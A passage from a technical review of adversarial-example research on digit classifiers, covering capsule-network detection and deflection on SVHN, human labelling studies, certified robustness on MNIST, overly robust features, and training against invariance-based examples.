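Kos and colleagues' definition required that people still recognise an altered image as its original class, so up to a third of these examples don't meet it. The reported success rates can't show this because they depend only on the decoder's output. Twelve images judged by three researchers are weak evidence of how often this happens, although the researchers took the images in order rather than choosing them by appearance.

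The two double images have a kind of ambiguity that MNIST lacks. MNIST digits are always white on black, but a house number can be lighter or darker than its wall. The viewer therefore has to decide whether the light or the dark areas form the digit, and one image can contain a different digit in each. Netzer and colleagues had found that people confuse digits with their backgrounds even without an attack.

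### Checking an answer by redrawing the image

The later studies use capsule networks, which output a vector (a list of numbers) for each class instead of the single score an ordinary classifier gives. The vector's magnitude measures the network's confidence in that class, and its values describe how the digit is drawn, such as its slant. A second network redraws the image from the winning class's vector, with the other nine vectors set to zero.

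Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, used the redrawing to detect attacks. If an attack makes the network answer "0" for a picture of a 7, the second network receives only the vector for 0. It tends to draw something like a 0, which is a poor copy of the 7. The detector therefore flags an image $x'$ as an attack when

$$\|r_c(x')-x'\|_2 > \theta, \qquad c=f(x'),$$

where $r_c(x')$ is the redrawing from the vector for class $c$, and $\theta$ is a threshold. Frosst and colleagues set $\theta$ so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images. ABS, the classifier described earlier, makes ten redrawings and chooses the class with the best one. A capsule network chooses the class first and uses the redrawing only as a check, which takes much less computing.

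### Why an undetected attack drifts towards the target

To escape detection, an attacker has to make the network both give the target answer and redraw the image well. Suppose the vector for 0 can only produce pictures of zeros. Then any undetected image that the network labels 0 lies within a distance $\theta$ of a picture of a zero. A successful attack must find such an image within the budget of the original 7, and that image is likely to look at least partly like a zero.

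The attack that Qin and colleagues designed in 2019 moves pixels in this direction explicitly. It alternates two steps. One is an ordinary PGD step towards the target answer. The other reduces the redrawing error:

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_\varepsilon\Bigl(\delta - \alpha(1-\beta)\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_\delta \|r_t(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|_2\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\beta$ sets the balance between the two steps, and the clip keeps every pixel within the budget. If the redrawing stayed fixed, this step would move each pixel towards its value in the redrawing, so a redrawing of a zero would make the image more like a zero. But the redrawing changes along with the image, so an attacker can also make progress by finding an image that the network happens to redraw well.

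On SVHN, the network learns to copy the whole square image, so the vector for 0 also has to describe the wall, the lighting and parts of neighbouring digits. The network may therefore be able to use that vector to redraw things other than zeros.

The l2 distance is also insensitive to faint digits. If a stroke covers 100 pixels and differs from the wall by 0.1 in each of the three colour channels, leaving it out of the redrawing produces an error of $\sqrt{300}\times 0.1 \approx 1.7$. A redrawing that includes the stroke but is off by 0.05 at each of the image's 3,072 values has an error of $\sqrt{3072}\times 0.05 \approx 2.8$. A threshold loose enough to allow slightly inaccurate walls can therefore also allow a missing stroke. Similarly, Qin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that l2 distance is a less meaningful proxy for visual similarity on SVHN than on simpler data.

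### From printed examples to undetected rates

Frosst and colleagues attacked 10 random SVHN images with 0 as the target, using an attack that also lowered the redrawing error. They report that several of the resulting images looked like zeros. In their discussion, they make the stronger claim that such images typically appeared to come from the target class.

Their attack took 100 steps of size 0.01. For their ordinary iterative attack, they set the budget to the step size times the number of steps. If they did the same here, the budget was 1, which is the entire brightness range, so the attack could turn an image into any digit. The zeros would then show what this attack produces without an effective limit, but not that a small budget is enough to produce them.

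In 2019, Qin and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeds against a capsule network and two convolutional networks that also redraw their input. One of the convolutional networks redraws it from a group of values that belongs to the predicted class, and the other from its whole last hidden layer. They chose the targets at random and tuned $\beta$ separately for each network to make the attack as strong as possible. The SVHN results for targeted attacks, as shares of all attacked images, were as follows.

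| Network | Classifier gave the target answer | Target answer and undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| Convolutional, class-specific redrawing | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Convolutional, general redrawing | 99.5% | 99.3% |

By the usual standard, all three defences failed. The attack's success rate against the capsule network was 82.0%, and the detector caught only 2.8 percentage points of that, or about 3% of the successful attacks. That is less than the 5% of clean images it flags by design. On MNIST, it caught about a third of the successful attacks on the capsule network.

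Qin and colleagues published a random sample of successful, undetected attacks with 0 as the target. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 25 levels out of 255, which is enough to erase any digit that differs from its wall by up to 50 levels. Many of the images that fooled the capsule network looked like zeros. They report that this rarely happens with a standard convolutional network.

A detector that accepts a picture of a zero labelled "0" is arguably working correctly, and Qin and colleagues write that this puts their undetected rates "in a new light". How much the rates change depends on how many of the undetected images had come to look like the target digit, which they did not count in 2019. If half had for the capsule network and none had for the class-specific convolutional network, the rates of genuine failure would be about 40% and 98% instead of 79% and 98%, and the capsule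 network's small lead in the table would become a large one.

Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, gave some indirect evidence that the capsule network relies on shapes that people also see. Attacks on the capsule network succeeded much more often when the source and target classes looked alike. Attacks on the two convolutional networks showed no such pattern.

### Making the change of digit the goal

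In their 2020 paper, Qin and colleagues turned this side effect into the purpose of the defence. They wanted attacks to be deflected, so that nobody could fool the network without drawing the target digit. To increase the pressure on the attacker, they combined three detectors. An image passes only if

- the redrawing for the winning class is close enough to the image, as before;
- that redrawing is closer to the image than the redrawings for the other nine classes;
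- the network gives the redrawing the same label as the image.

For an attack with target $t$, these conditions are

$$\|r_t(x')-x'\|_2 \le \theta, \qquad \|r_t(x')-x'\|_2 \le \|r_c(x')-x'\|_2 \ \text{ for every } c, \qquad f(r_t(x')) = t.$$

Comparing the ten redrawings could fix much of the weakness with faint digits. If they all copy the wall equally badly, the wall no longer affects which one is closest. In the earlier example, a redrawing that includes the stroke has an error of 2.8, while one that leaves it out has an error of about 3.3. Both might pass a fixed threshold, but comparing them would pick the one with the stroke. An attacker would then need a zero-shaped redrawing to match the image better than a redrawing of the source digit does.

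However, deflection does not protect the original information. If an attacker alters a photograph of house number 7 until everyone reads it as 0, a deflecting network also classifies it as 0, and a parcel delivered using that label still goes to the wrong house.

### The labelling study

To find out whether the attacks had really changed the digits, Qin and colleagues had people label 1,500 SVHN images from five sets. The attacks used a budget of 16/255. Each image received five labels, and the labellers had to choose a digit from 0 to 9. They could choose the source digit, unlike Zhou and Firestone's participants.

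The main result, from the 2020 study, is that people read 69.7% of the successful, undetected black-box attacks on the capsule network as the target class, compared with 14.3% for an ordinary convolutional network. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the network's parameters. In their 2019 experiments, Qin and colleagues made such attacks by training a second network with the same design, attacking it, and trying the resulting images on the original.

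The gap of 55 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, since the margins of error would be about 9 and 7 points even with only 100 images behind each percentage. The budget alone can't explain the gap either, because it allowed the same size of change at every pixel for both networks. To fool the capsule network and its detectors, the attacker had to do something that was mostly unnecessary against the ordinary network.

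Random misreading is unlikely to explain most of the 14.3%. Netzer and colleagues estimated that people misread about 2% of clean SVHN digits, and a random misreading would seldom match the attacker's chosen digit. So some attacks on an ordinary network, perhaps one in seven, also turn the digit into the target at a budget that Qin and colleagues call typical. That is more often than "rarely", which was their impression from the printed images in 2019. An ordinary SVHN robustness score at 16/255 probably counts some of these attacks as the classifier's mistakes.

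White-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network, were deflected less often, though the paper's text doesn't give the percentage. A likely reason is that an image made on one network fools another only if it exploits something they share. Two networks trained on the same digits share the shapes of the digits, but not every quirk of their parameters. Menn and colleagues' averaged perturbations relied on the same effect. A white-box attacker can also exploit the network's quirks, and may need to change the digit less.

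Security researchers usually judge a defence by its performance against an attacker who knows everything about it. The deflecting network did worse against that kind of attacker than its best-known figure, 69.7%, suggests.

### Which images the percentages cover

Qin and colleagues report the 69.7% in their results section as a share of the images on which all five labels agreed, but in their conclusion as a share of undetected black-box attacks. The two would be the same only if the labellers had agreed on every image.

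Requiring five identical labels removes most ambiguous digits. If each labeller independently has an 80% chance of reading an image as the target and 20% as the source, all five agree only about a third of the time. If the two readings are equally likely, they agree one time in sixteen. The requirement would also remove some clean images, since five people who are each 98% accurate would all label an image correctly only about 90% of the time.

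The share of undetected attacks that had clearly become the target therefore depends on how many images survived. The table shows this share for three hypothetical cases.

| Images with five identical labels | Read as the target | Read as another digit | No unanimous label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.7% | 30.3% | 0% |
| 80% | 55.8% | 24.2% | 20% |
| 60% | 41.8% | 18.2% | 40% |

The lower rows are quite possible, since Riccio and Tonella discarded about a quarter or more of their SVHN images over disagreements between just two workers. Ambiguity lowers the shares of both clear deflections and clear failures, so it does not plainly favour or harm the defence. But it means that the figure of 69.7% of attacks deflected may be too high, possibly by a lot.

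Images where the attack erased the old digit without drawing a new one would mostly drop out too, because the labellers could not answer "no digit" and their guesses would rarely agree.

The study also covers only attacks that changed the network's answer and escaped all three detectors. Suppose that 20% of all attempts did so and that every image had a clear label. Then 14% of all attempts would be deflected and 6% would be genuine failures, but the usual score would count all 20% as failures. If 80% of attempts did so instead, genuine failures would make up 24% of attempts, although the deflected share of these undetected attacks would still be 69.7%. A high deflected share is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the rate of undetected attacks is also given.

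People's readings of the other attacked images would be useful too. If the detectors flag an image that everyone reads as a zero and the network labels "0", they have rejected a correct answer. If an attack fails because the network keeps its original answer, people may still see a different digit, which would make the network's answer an invariance error. A budget large enough to deflect so many successful attacks is probably large enough to produce some of these errors.

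The remaining 30.3% of unanimously labelled images were not deflected, because people agreed on a different digit from the one the network gave. These are ordinary adversarial examples that passed three detectors, so they still count as failures of the defence.

Deflection also worked less well on the photographs of CIFAR-10 than on SVHN. Qin and colleagues found that the undetected attacks on CIFAR-10 did not reliably resemble their target classes. One explanation is that an attacker can turn one digit into another by changing a few strokes, while turning an aeroplane into a dog requires changes all over the picture. If so, the high share on SVHN is due as much to the house numbers, many of which are faint, as to the capsule network.

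In a doctoral dissertation on this work, *Detecting, Diagnosing, Deflecting and Designing Adversarial Attacks*, Qin infers from the deflected attacks that a limit on an lp norm is not enough to keep an image in its class. This conclusion does not depend on any of these percentages, because a single clear example would establish it and the labellers agreed on many.

### A test by other researchers

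Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, tested the 2019 version of the defence, which has only the threshold detector. They suspected that capsule networks had looked robust partly because they are awkward to attack. In a capsule network, many small units vote on each class, and a repeated weighting procedure called routing combines the votes. They think routing obscures the gradients that PGD uses, so their attack skips routing and works on the average of the votes.

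On a capsule network for SVHN without a detector, the vote attack reduced accuracy to 8.1% at a budget of 12/255, compared with 34.8% under standard PGD. They then added the detector, using the capsule design from the earlier studies. The table gives their results for untargeted PGD.

| Attack | Classifier fooled | Fooled and undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ignoring the detector | 99.6% | 92.2% |
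| On the votes, ignoring the detector | 99.9% | 93.3% |
| Standard, also lowering the redrawing error | 97.8% | 94.7% |
| On the votes, also lowering the redrawing error | 100% | 96.8% |

Another entry in the same results, for a one-step attack, has slightly more undetected attacks than successful ones. This is impossible by definition, so small differences between these figures deserve little weight.

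On SVHN, an attacker who ignored the detector still evaded it more than nine times in ten. The detector's threshold must therefore have given the attacker very little reason to draw the target digit, whatever its effect on MNIST.

Yet some digits appeared to change in this study as well. Gu and colleagues showed randomly selected SVHN images that they had attacked with 0 as the target, using the step that lowers the redrawing error. No outside labellers judged the images, but some looked like a 0 at a budget of only 12/255, about half of what Qin and colleagues used for the images they showed in 2019. Others, such as those with a large digit or thin strokes, did not. The standard attack and the vote attack produced similar-looking images.

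If the threshold did not force the change, the attack itself may have caused it. The step that lowers the redrawing error moves pixels towards a picture of the target, even when the attacker doesn't need it to escape detection. If this step caused the change, an attacker could skip it, still fool the network and its detector, and perhaps leave the digit readable. The capsule network's own gradients may also produce strokes rather than noise, as those of adversarially trained networks do, in which case skipping the step would change little. Showing people images made with and without the step would distinguish these explanations, but no one seems to have done so.

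The 2020 network is harder to judge, because its other two detectors may force an attack to make the image look like the target digit, even though the threshold does not. No independent test of it seems to have appeared. Defences from this period often did badly when outsiders attacked them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) showed that 13 recent ones were vulnerable to attacks adapted to them. The 69.7% figure covers only images from an attack by the group that built the network. A better attack could get past the same detectors with smaller changes to the digit, and people would then read fewer of the images as the target.

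## Can a certified classifier be wrong about a changed digit?

When an attacker turns a 3 into a 5 and the classifier still answers "3", it has made an invariance error, but the usual test counts the answer as robust. Tramèr and colleagues made such images from MNIST digits and tested them on a classifier proven to keep its answers constant within the perturbation budget. The classifier almost always kept its original answer, as proven, so it was wrong about nearly every digit that had changed.

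### Changing a digit within the budget

Because human labels are expensive, Tramèr and colleagues made one set of images without using a classifier, had people label it, and ran every classifier on it. To find a small change that produces a different digit, their attack uses strokes from real digits. The l0 version tries to change few pixels.

1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and all the training images of other digits, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
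2. Rotate each training image by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, shear it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%. These changes should not affect which digit it shows.
3. Keep the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the published example, this is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and sort them into clusters.
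5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
6. Use an image generator to estimate how plausible each candidate is as a picture of a particular digit, and choose the final image on that basis.

The last three steps remove differences that don't affect the digit's identity, which halves the number of changed pixels on average. In the example, one candidate adds ink at the bottom of the new 3, but the image already shows a 3 without it.

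The l-infinity version skips the clustering because every pixel has its own budget. It moves each pixel towards the aligned target digit as far as the budget allows, which superimposes the two digits. One member of the team also altered 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of an image's labels agreed on a digit other than the original.

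| Images | Label changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| l0 attack, median of 25 pixels | 55% |
| l-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| l-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| l-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The rates of 55% for the l0 attack and 21% for the automatic l-infinity attack at 0.3 may be a little high. In an earlier account of the experiment, from 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues give the same two figures in a table but 48% and 14% in the text. The higher figures may include images whose most common label changed but had less than 70% agreement. Both papers count such images as changed when choosing which images to test classifiers on.

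At a budget of 0.4, a person changed more than twice as many digits as the automatic attack, which can only copy existing digits. A person can pick whichever small change makes the new digit readable. The automatic rate therefore underestimates how many digits an attacker could change.

People often saw the new digit at 0.4, even though strokes found only in the source keep a brightness of at least 0.6 and new strokes on a black background reach only 0.4. This is probably because some changes need little erasing. A 3 becomes an 8 when new strokes close its gaps, and a 1 becomes a 7 or a 4 with a few additions. The automatic l-infinity attack always paired 1s with 7s or 4s because these targets gave more convincing images. Jacobsen and colleagues also found some pairs of digits easier to attack than others, and concluded that a single budget may not suit a whole data set.

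### Which classifiers follow the change

Tramèr and colleagues next compared several classifiers' answers with people's, using only the images whose label had changed. The table shows how often they agreed, beside the usual robust accuracy, which counts the old label as correct. For the l0 norm, robust accuracy covers changes of up to 25 pixels. An asterisk marks changes that are larger than the defence is meant to resist, or of a different kind.

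| Classifier | l0: robust accuracy | l0: agreement with people | 0.3: robust accuracy | 0.3: agreement with people | 0.4: robust accuracy | 0.4: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| l0 Sparse, a defence for the l0 norm | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19%* | 0% | 27%* |
| Binary ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
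| Adversarial training, l-infinity 0.3 | 0% | 56%* | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16%* |
| Adversarial training, l2 budget 2 | 40% | 27%* | 1% | 5%* | 0% | 19%* |

At a budget of 0.3, the two classifiers with the highest robust accuracy, 92% and 77%, did not match people's labels on any of the changed digits. The undefended network matched them on a third of the changed digits, although an ordinary attack fools it every time. None of the six classifiers does well on both robust accuracy and matching people's labels.

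The table is also noisy. The 0.3 results appear to cover only 21 images, so 33% and 19% correspond to seven images and four. The order is less clear under the l0 norm, where Binary ABS has the highest robust accuracy yet agrees with people more often than the network with l2 adversarial training.

The comparison with an undefended network depends on which network is used. Tramèr and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a common convolutional design, which agreed with people on 80% of the l0 images. The baseline in the 2019 account agreed on 54%, slightly less than ABS and the network with l-infinity adversarial training. At a budget of 0.3, that baseline scored 0%, like most of the defended classifiers.

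Tramèr and colleagues found stronger evidence by training the same network design at budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the training budget rose, robust accuracy increased and agreement with people on changed digits fell. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one on these images.

The two effects also extended to different distances. A network adversarially trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, so its resistance to ordinary attacks did not extend far beyond its training budget. But it was still worse than the undefended network at recognizing when a change of 0.3 or more had turned one digit into another.

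### What the certificate proves

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, built the certified classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested. The proofs rely on interval bound propagation. This method replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it, then follows these ranges through the network. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds $b$. If each input lies within $r$ of a central value $\mu$, the output $z$ satisfies

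$$W\mu + b - |W|\,r \ \le\ z \ \le\ W\mu + b + |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the small example of a network that outputs $2-\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ for inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the maximum lies between 0 and 2, and so does the output. These bounds prove, without testing any inputs, that the output is never negative.

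For a digit with the label $y$, the method computes a lower bound on $Z_y - Z_j$, the difference between the score for $y$ and the score for each other digit $j$. If all nine bounds are positive, the classifier outputs $y$ for every image within the budget. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, so a proof can fail even when no attack exists. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the bounds tight. Early in training, a more precise but slower method supplies part of the bound.

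Their best MNIST classifier at a budget of 0.4 misclassified 2.17% of clean images and 9.47% of images under a 200-step PGD attack. It was either wrong or could not be proven robust on 12.06% of test images, which leaves a certified accuracy of about 87.9%, a figure Tramèr and colleagues give as 87%.

These calculations take the label $y$ from the data set and don't depend on what the altered image looks like. Tramèr and colleagues ran the classifier on all 100 of the images they made automatically at 0.4, including those in which people still saw the original digit. It gave the original label on 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 images made by hand.

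These figures are almost exactly what a classifier would get by never changing its answer. If 37 of the 100 automatic images show a new digit, repeating the old label is correct on the other 63. If 44 of the 50 hand-made images do, it is correct on 6, or 12%. (The paper's introduction gives 60% for the automatic images, but its results give 63%, which fits this arithmetic.) Tramèr and colleagues compare the 12% to chance, but the classifier was consistently giving the old digit rather than guessing.

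The certified classifier departed from the old label on only 4 of the 100 automatic images, and its labels matched people's on 63. Always keeping the old label would also have produced 63 matches, because 63 of the digits were unchanged. The 4 departures must therefore have gained as many matches on changed digits as they lost on unchanged ones, so the classifier gave the new digit on at most 2 of the 37 changed images.

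For a certified image, the error follows from the proof itself. If any permitted change turns the digit into another one, the classifier must be wrong there, because it cannot change its answer. A person could change 88% of the sampled digits at a budget of 0.4, and the classifier has certificates for about 87% of test images. If the sample is typical, at least 75% of test images belong to both groups, since

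$$88\% + 87\% - 100\% = 75\%.$$

For at most 25% of test images, rather than 87%, the classifier then agrees with people on every change within the budget. With only 50 hand-made images, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

Defenders of the certificate can point out that it makes no guarantee about how people read an image, and Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct. It rules out every attack that tries to change the classifier's answer without changing the digit, which is useful for the many permitted images that still show the original. But it is a mistake to read 87% as the share of digits on which nobody can make the classifier wrong.

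This also matters, though less, at the customary budget of 0.3. Mao and colleagues still use that budget in their benchmark of certified training and report a best certified accuracy of 93.95%, scored against the original labels. If a person can change 26% of digits at 0.3, the same arithmetic shows that such a classifier must make this error on some version of at least 20% of test images. That 26% represents only 13 hand-made images, so the true minimum could be well below or above 20%. Each further percentage point of certified accuracy would raise the minimum by one point.

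Mao and colleagues also report a certified accuracy of 98.52% at a budget of 0.1. New strokes with a brightness of 0.1 on black are much harder to see, so the problem probably affects this certificate far less. However, Tramèr and colleagues did not ask people about images changed by so little.

Newer certificates can cover changes that a norm measures poorly. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) varies the degree of a meaningful change to an image and proves over which ranges the prediction stays constant. Such a proof doesn't show whether the prediction should stay constant, which depends on whether the change alters the class.

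### Features that are too robust

A classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% has learned to predict the labels of new test images from cues that survive a change of 0.4 at every pixel. Such a change often alters how people read a digit, so the classifier must be relying on different cues from the ones people use. Tramèr and colleagues call the classifier's cues overly robust features.

Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In handwriting generally, this number is presumably a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, because it also depends on the digit's size and the pen's width. It is a fairly good clue in MNIST, where all digits have been fitted to the same box. It is also hard to attack because, as with rounding, a change of 0.4 moves few pixels past 0.5.

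Tramèr and colleagues show how such a feature can mislead training with an artificial problem that has two classes, −1 and +1. Let $z$ be the class of an input, with both classes equally likely. The input has $d+2$ features:

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} z & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1+\tfrac{1}{k}\bigr) \\ -z & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2} \sim \mathcal{N}\Bigl(\frac{z}{\sqrt d},\, k\Bigr).$$

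The last expression means that each remaining feature is random, with mean $z/\sqrt d$ and variance $k$. The true label is defined as the sign of $x_1$, so $x_1$ represents the digit's shape.

The constant $k$ controls how informative the other features are. In the world at large, $k$ might be 100, and $x_2$ then matches the class only 50.5% of the time. A data set is tidier than the world because its makers have removed odd inputs and standardised the rest. Tramèr and colleagues represent this by a $k$ just above 1. With $k = 1.02$, $x_2$ matches the class 99% of the time. (They also give a small share of the inputs wrong labels, which the figures below leave out.)

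Suppose a classifier uses only the sign of $x_2$, and the l-infinity budget is 0.99. One typical input of class +1 has $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 1$.

1. The attacker lowers $x_1$ by 0.99, to −0.49. The true label is now −1.
2. The attacker can lower $x_2$ only to 0.01, which is still positive. The classifier still answers +1.

This classifier has a robust accuracy of 99% by the usual measure, but an attacker can always alter the input so that the classifier's prediction differs from the altered input's true label. A classifier that used $x_1$ would always match the true label, but its robust accuracy by the usual measure would be 0% at this budget, because the attacker can always reverse the sign of $x_1$. Training that counts the original label as correct therefore favours the wrong feature.

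The remaining features explain ordinary adversarial examples. Each is only weakly correlated with the class, but an ordinary classifier gains accuracy by combining thousands of them. An attacker can then change the classifier's answer without changing the true label by shifting every feature by a small amount, on the order of $1/\sqrt d$.

In this problem, the harm from overly robust features is unavoidable only at budgets above 0.5. Below that, the attacker cannot reverse $x_1$, so a classifier that uses it can be both robust and correct. The model therefore does not fully explain why MNIST networks trained at budgets below 0.1 also did worse on changed digits.

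An earlier experiment found the same behavior in real networks without adversarial training. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) added one pixel to each MNIST training image, whose position revealed the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misread 73.8% of test digits that lacked the extra pixel. The digits were still readable, so the network had learned to ignore most of what a person would use. When the clue was a background texture instead, and the test images paired textures with digits at random, the error was 87.8%.

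Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit on how much an image could change when they made the invariance-based examples in the 2018 paper. They used an invertible network, whose last layer keeps enough information to reconstruct the input exactly. The predicted digit depends on only ten of the numbers in that layer, one per digit. They combined these ten numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. They obtained similar results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and with a standard network that is not invertible.

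Ordinary training can therefore leave a classifier insensitive to large changes in an image. Tramèr and colleagues found that training for robustness can make it even less sensitive to changes within the perturbation limit.

### Training against both errors

A classifier with no ordinary adversarial examples can still miss a change of digit. One that answers "3" to everything misses every such change, yet no attack can make it change its answer. Jacobsen and colleagues give a less extreme example in their 2019 paper. Points lie on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier uses a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of its 500 coordinates. It is almost perfect on ordinary test points.

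An attacker can move a point from the inner to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's output, by changing only the coordinates the classifier ignores. An attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere, shrinking the coordinates the classifier uses and enlarging the others, until the classifier wrongly labels it "inner". The first attack works only on points that start on the inner sphere and the second only on points that start on the outer sphere, so a test that uses one attack misses the errors the other would find.

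In the artificial problem with $x_1$ and $x_2$, researchers who know that $x_2$ should not matter can give it random values during training, which forces the classifier to use $x_1$. Tramèr and colleagues did something similar on MNIST by rotating and shifting the training digits before attacking them. For each digit they tried 10 random rotations and shifts, ran 40 PGD steps on each, and trained on the strongest result.

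Networks trained this way matched human labels more often on digits changed by up to 0.4. They were also harder to train to high robust accuracy at large budgets, as one would expect if part of that accuracy had come from overly robust features. But the remedy was only partial, because networks trained against large perturbations still matched human labels less often than an undefended network did.

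Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, took the more direct approach and trained on changed digits. They made 500 with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and asked ten people to label them. They tested on 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had changed by hand and on 100 ordinary adversarial examples with a budget of 0.3. The table shows the results of training with people's labels.

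| Training | Clean digits | Ordinary adversarial examples | Changed digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then changed digits | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then changed digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of example together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows support the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues found. Adversarial training raised accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples by 89 points but lowered it on changed digits by 22. Adding changed digits afterwards recovered some of that loss but undid much of the resistance to ordinary attacks. Training on both kinds of example together gave the best compromise, though it still did worse on changed digits than ordinary training did.

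Rauter and colleagues calculate that the combined method is the best choice only if changed digits make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks a classifier faces. The gain from 57.9% to 71.0% is uncertain, since a test of 100 images gives each figure a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Training was also unstable. At one earlier point, the combined network reached 87% on ordinary adversarial examples and 76% on changed digits, both better than its final results.

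The experiment also shows why people have to supply the labels. When Rauter and colleagues used the original image's label, accuracy on changed digits fell to between 26% and 28%. One of these networks scored only 7.9% on clean digits, worse than guessing, so its training had failed. The study tested the idea on only 500 examples, all from one algorithm.

In their 2018 remedy, which needs no changed digits, Jacobsen and colleagues train a second classifier to read the digit from the numbers that the main classifier ignores, and train the network to make this impossible. All the information about the digit then has to go into the ten numbers that decide the answer. With this method, the invertible network's error fell from 57.1% to 34.7% on digits without the extra pixel, and from 73.7% to 60.0% with shuffled textures. As Rauter and colleagues point out, the paper does not report how well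 the network resists ordinary attacks.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) use a network's own predictions in place of human labels. They work mainly with CIFAR-10, where an attack of 16/255 can make a frog look partly like a deer. Standard adversarial training would still train the network to label that image "frog". Raising the perturbation bound in standard training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on clean images from 81.1% to 64.9%, which Addepalli and colleagues attribute to such conflicts between label and image.

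Their method alternates between two kinds of attacked image. For images that may have changed class, the network learns to match a mixture of its predictions for the clean image and for a more strongly attacked version, so the answer can move towards "deer". For the other kind, the attack penalises visible change, and the network learns to match its prediction for the clean image.

Addepalli and colleagues report better robust accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But their training works only to the extent that the network's predictions match what people see. They did not have people label the attacked images, so their results do not show how often the trained network misses a change of class.

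### Rare images and an unusual data set

One could object that nobody writes digits like these, and the success rates don't measure how often a classifier would meet one by accident. Tramèr and colleagues chose the source images at random but then searched for the changes, and the most effective images came from a person who knew what the experiment was for.

But the same is true of ordinary adversarial examples, and robust accuracy is meant to describe the worst permitted image, not a typical one. It also doesn't matter who made an image if it is within the budget and other people agree on what it shows. The objection is stronger at a budget of 0.3, where even a person using an image editor failed to change about three-quarters of the digits. Most MNIST digits may well be safe from this error at the customary budget, or at least hard to change.

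A second objection is that MNIST is a special case. Its nearly black-and-white pixels make features such as the count of bright pixels unusually stable, and few other image tasks allow a classifier to be robust to such large changes. Tramèr and colleagues reply that the trade-off will appear in other tasks once researchers can train strongly robust classifiers for them. They point to defences that aim for robustness to changes of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, although earlier work had shown that changes of this size can turn an image of one class into another.

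Later work outside MNIST supports part of this reply. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) move one photograph step by step towards another, choosing directions that barely affect the classifier's confidence. In one case, a picture of a goose came to look like a Scottish terrier while the network remained highly confident that it showed a goose. The method worked for almost any pair of images they tried, with both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. But the changes far exceed the usual perturbation budgets, so they resemble the 2018 experiments more than the certified case.

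Researchers have described the same error in other kinds of data. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "over-robustness" in classifiers for networks of linked items, where the usual test counts an item as robust even after its true class has changed. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) trains language classifiers against both this error and the opposite one, in which the prediction changes though the true class has not, and reports improvement on both.

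Faint house numbers in SVHN are easy to change at budgets of 8/255 or 16/255, so a robust classifier is likely to keep its old answer on some images where the digit has changed. None of these studies counted such errors, which would require human labels for the attacked images on which the classifier kept its answer.

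## Can attacks be made to keep the digit's meaning?

A pixel budget limits how much an attacker may change an image, in the hope that the digit will survive. The alternative is to drop the budget and make the digit's survival the condition. The attacker may then change any number of pixels, provided that people still give the image its source label $s$ and the classifier does not:

$$\mathcal{O}(x') = s, \qquad f(x') \neq s.$$

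This rule allows large, harmless changes, such as moving a 3 two pixels to the side, and forbids small changes that turn a 3 into a 5. No program can compute $\mathcal{O}$, so these attacks use a substitute for human judgement during the search, and people check the results afterwards. In the two main attack studies, people confirmed the source digit in 85% to 96% of MNIST images and 84% to 92% of SVHN images. Software-testing tools that generate digits in similar ways have often done much worse.

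### Searching an image generator

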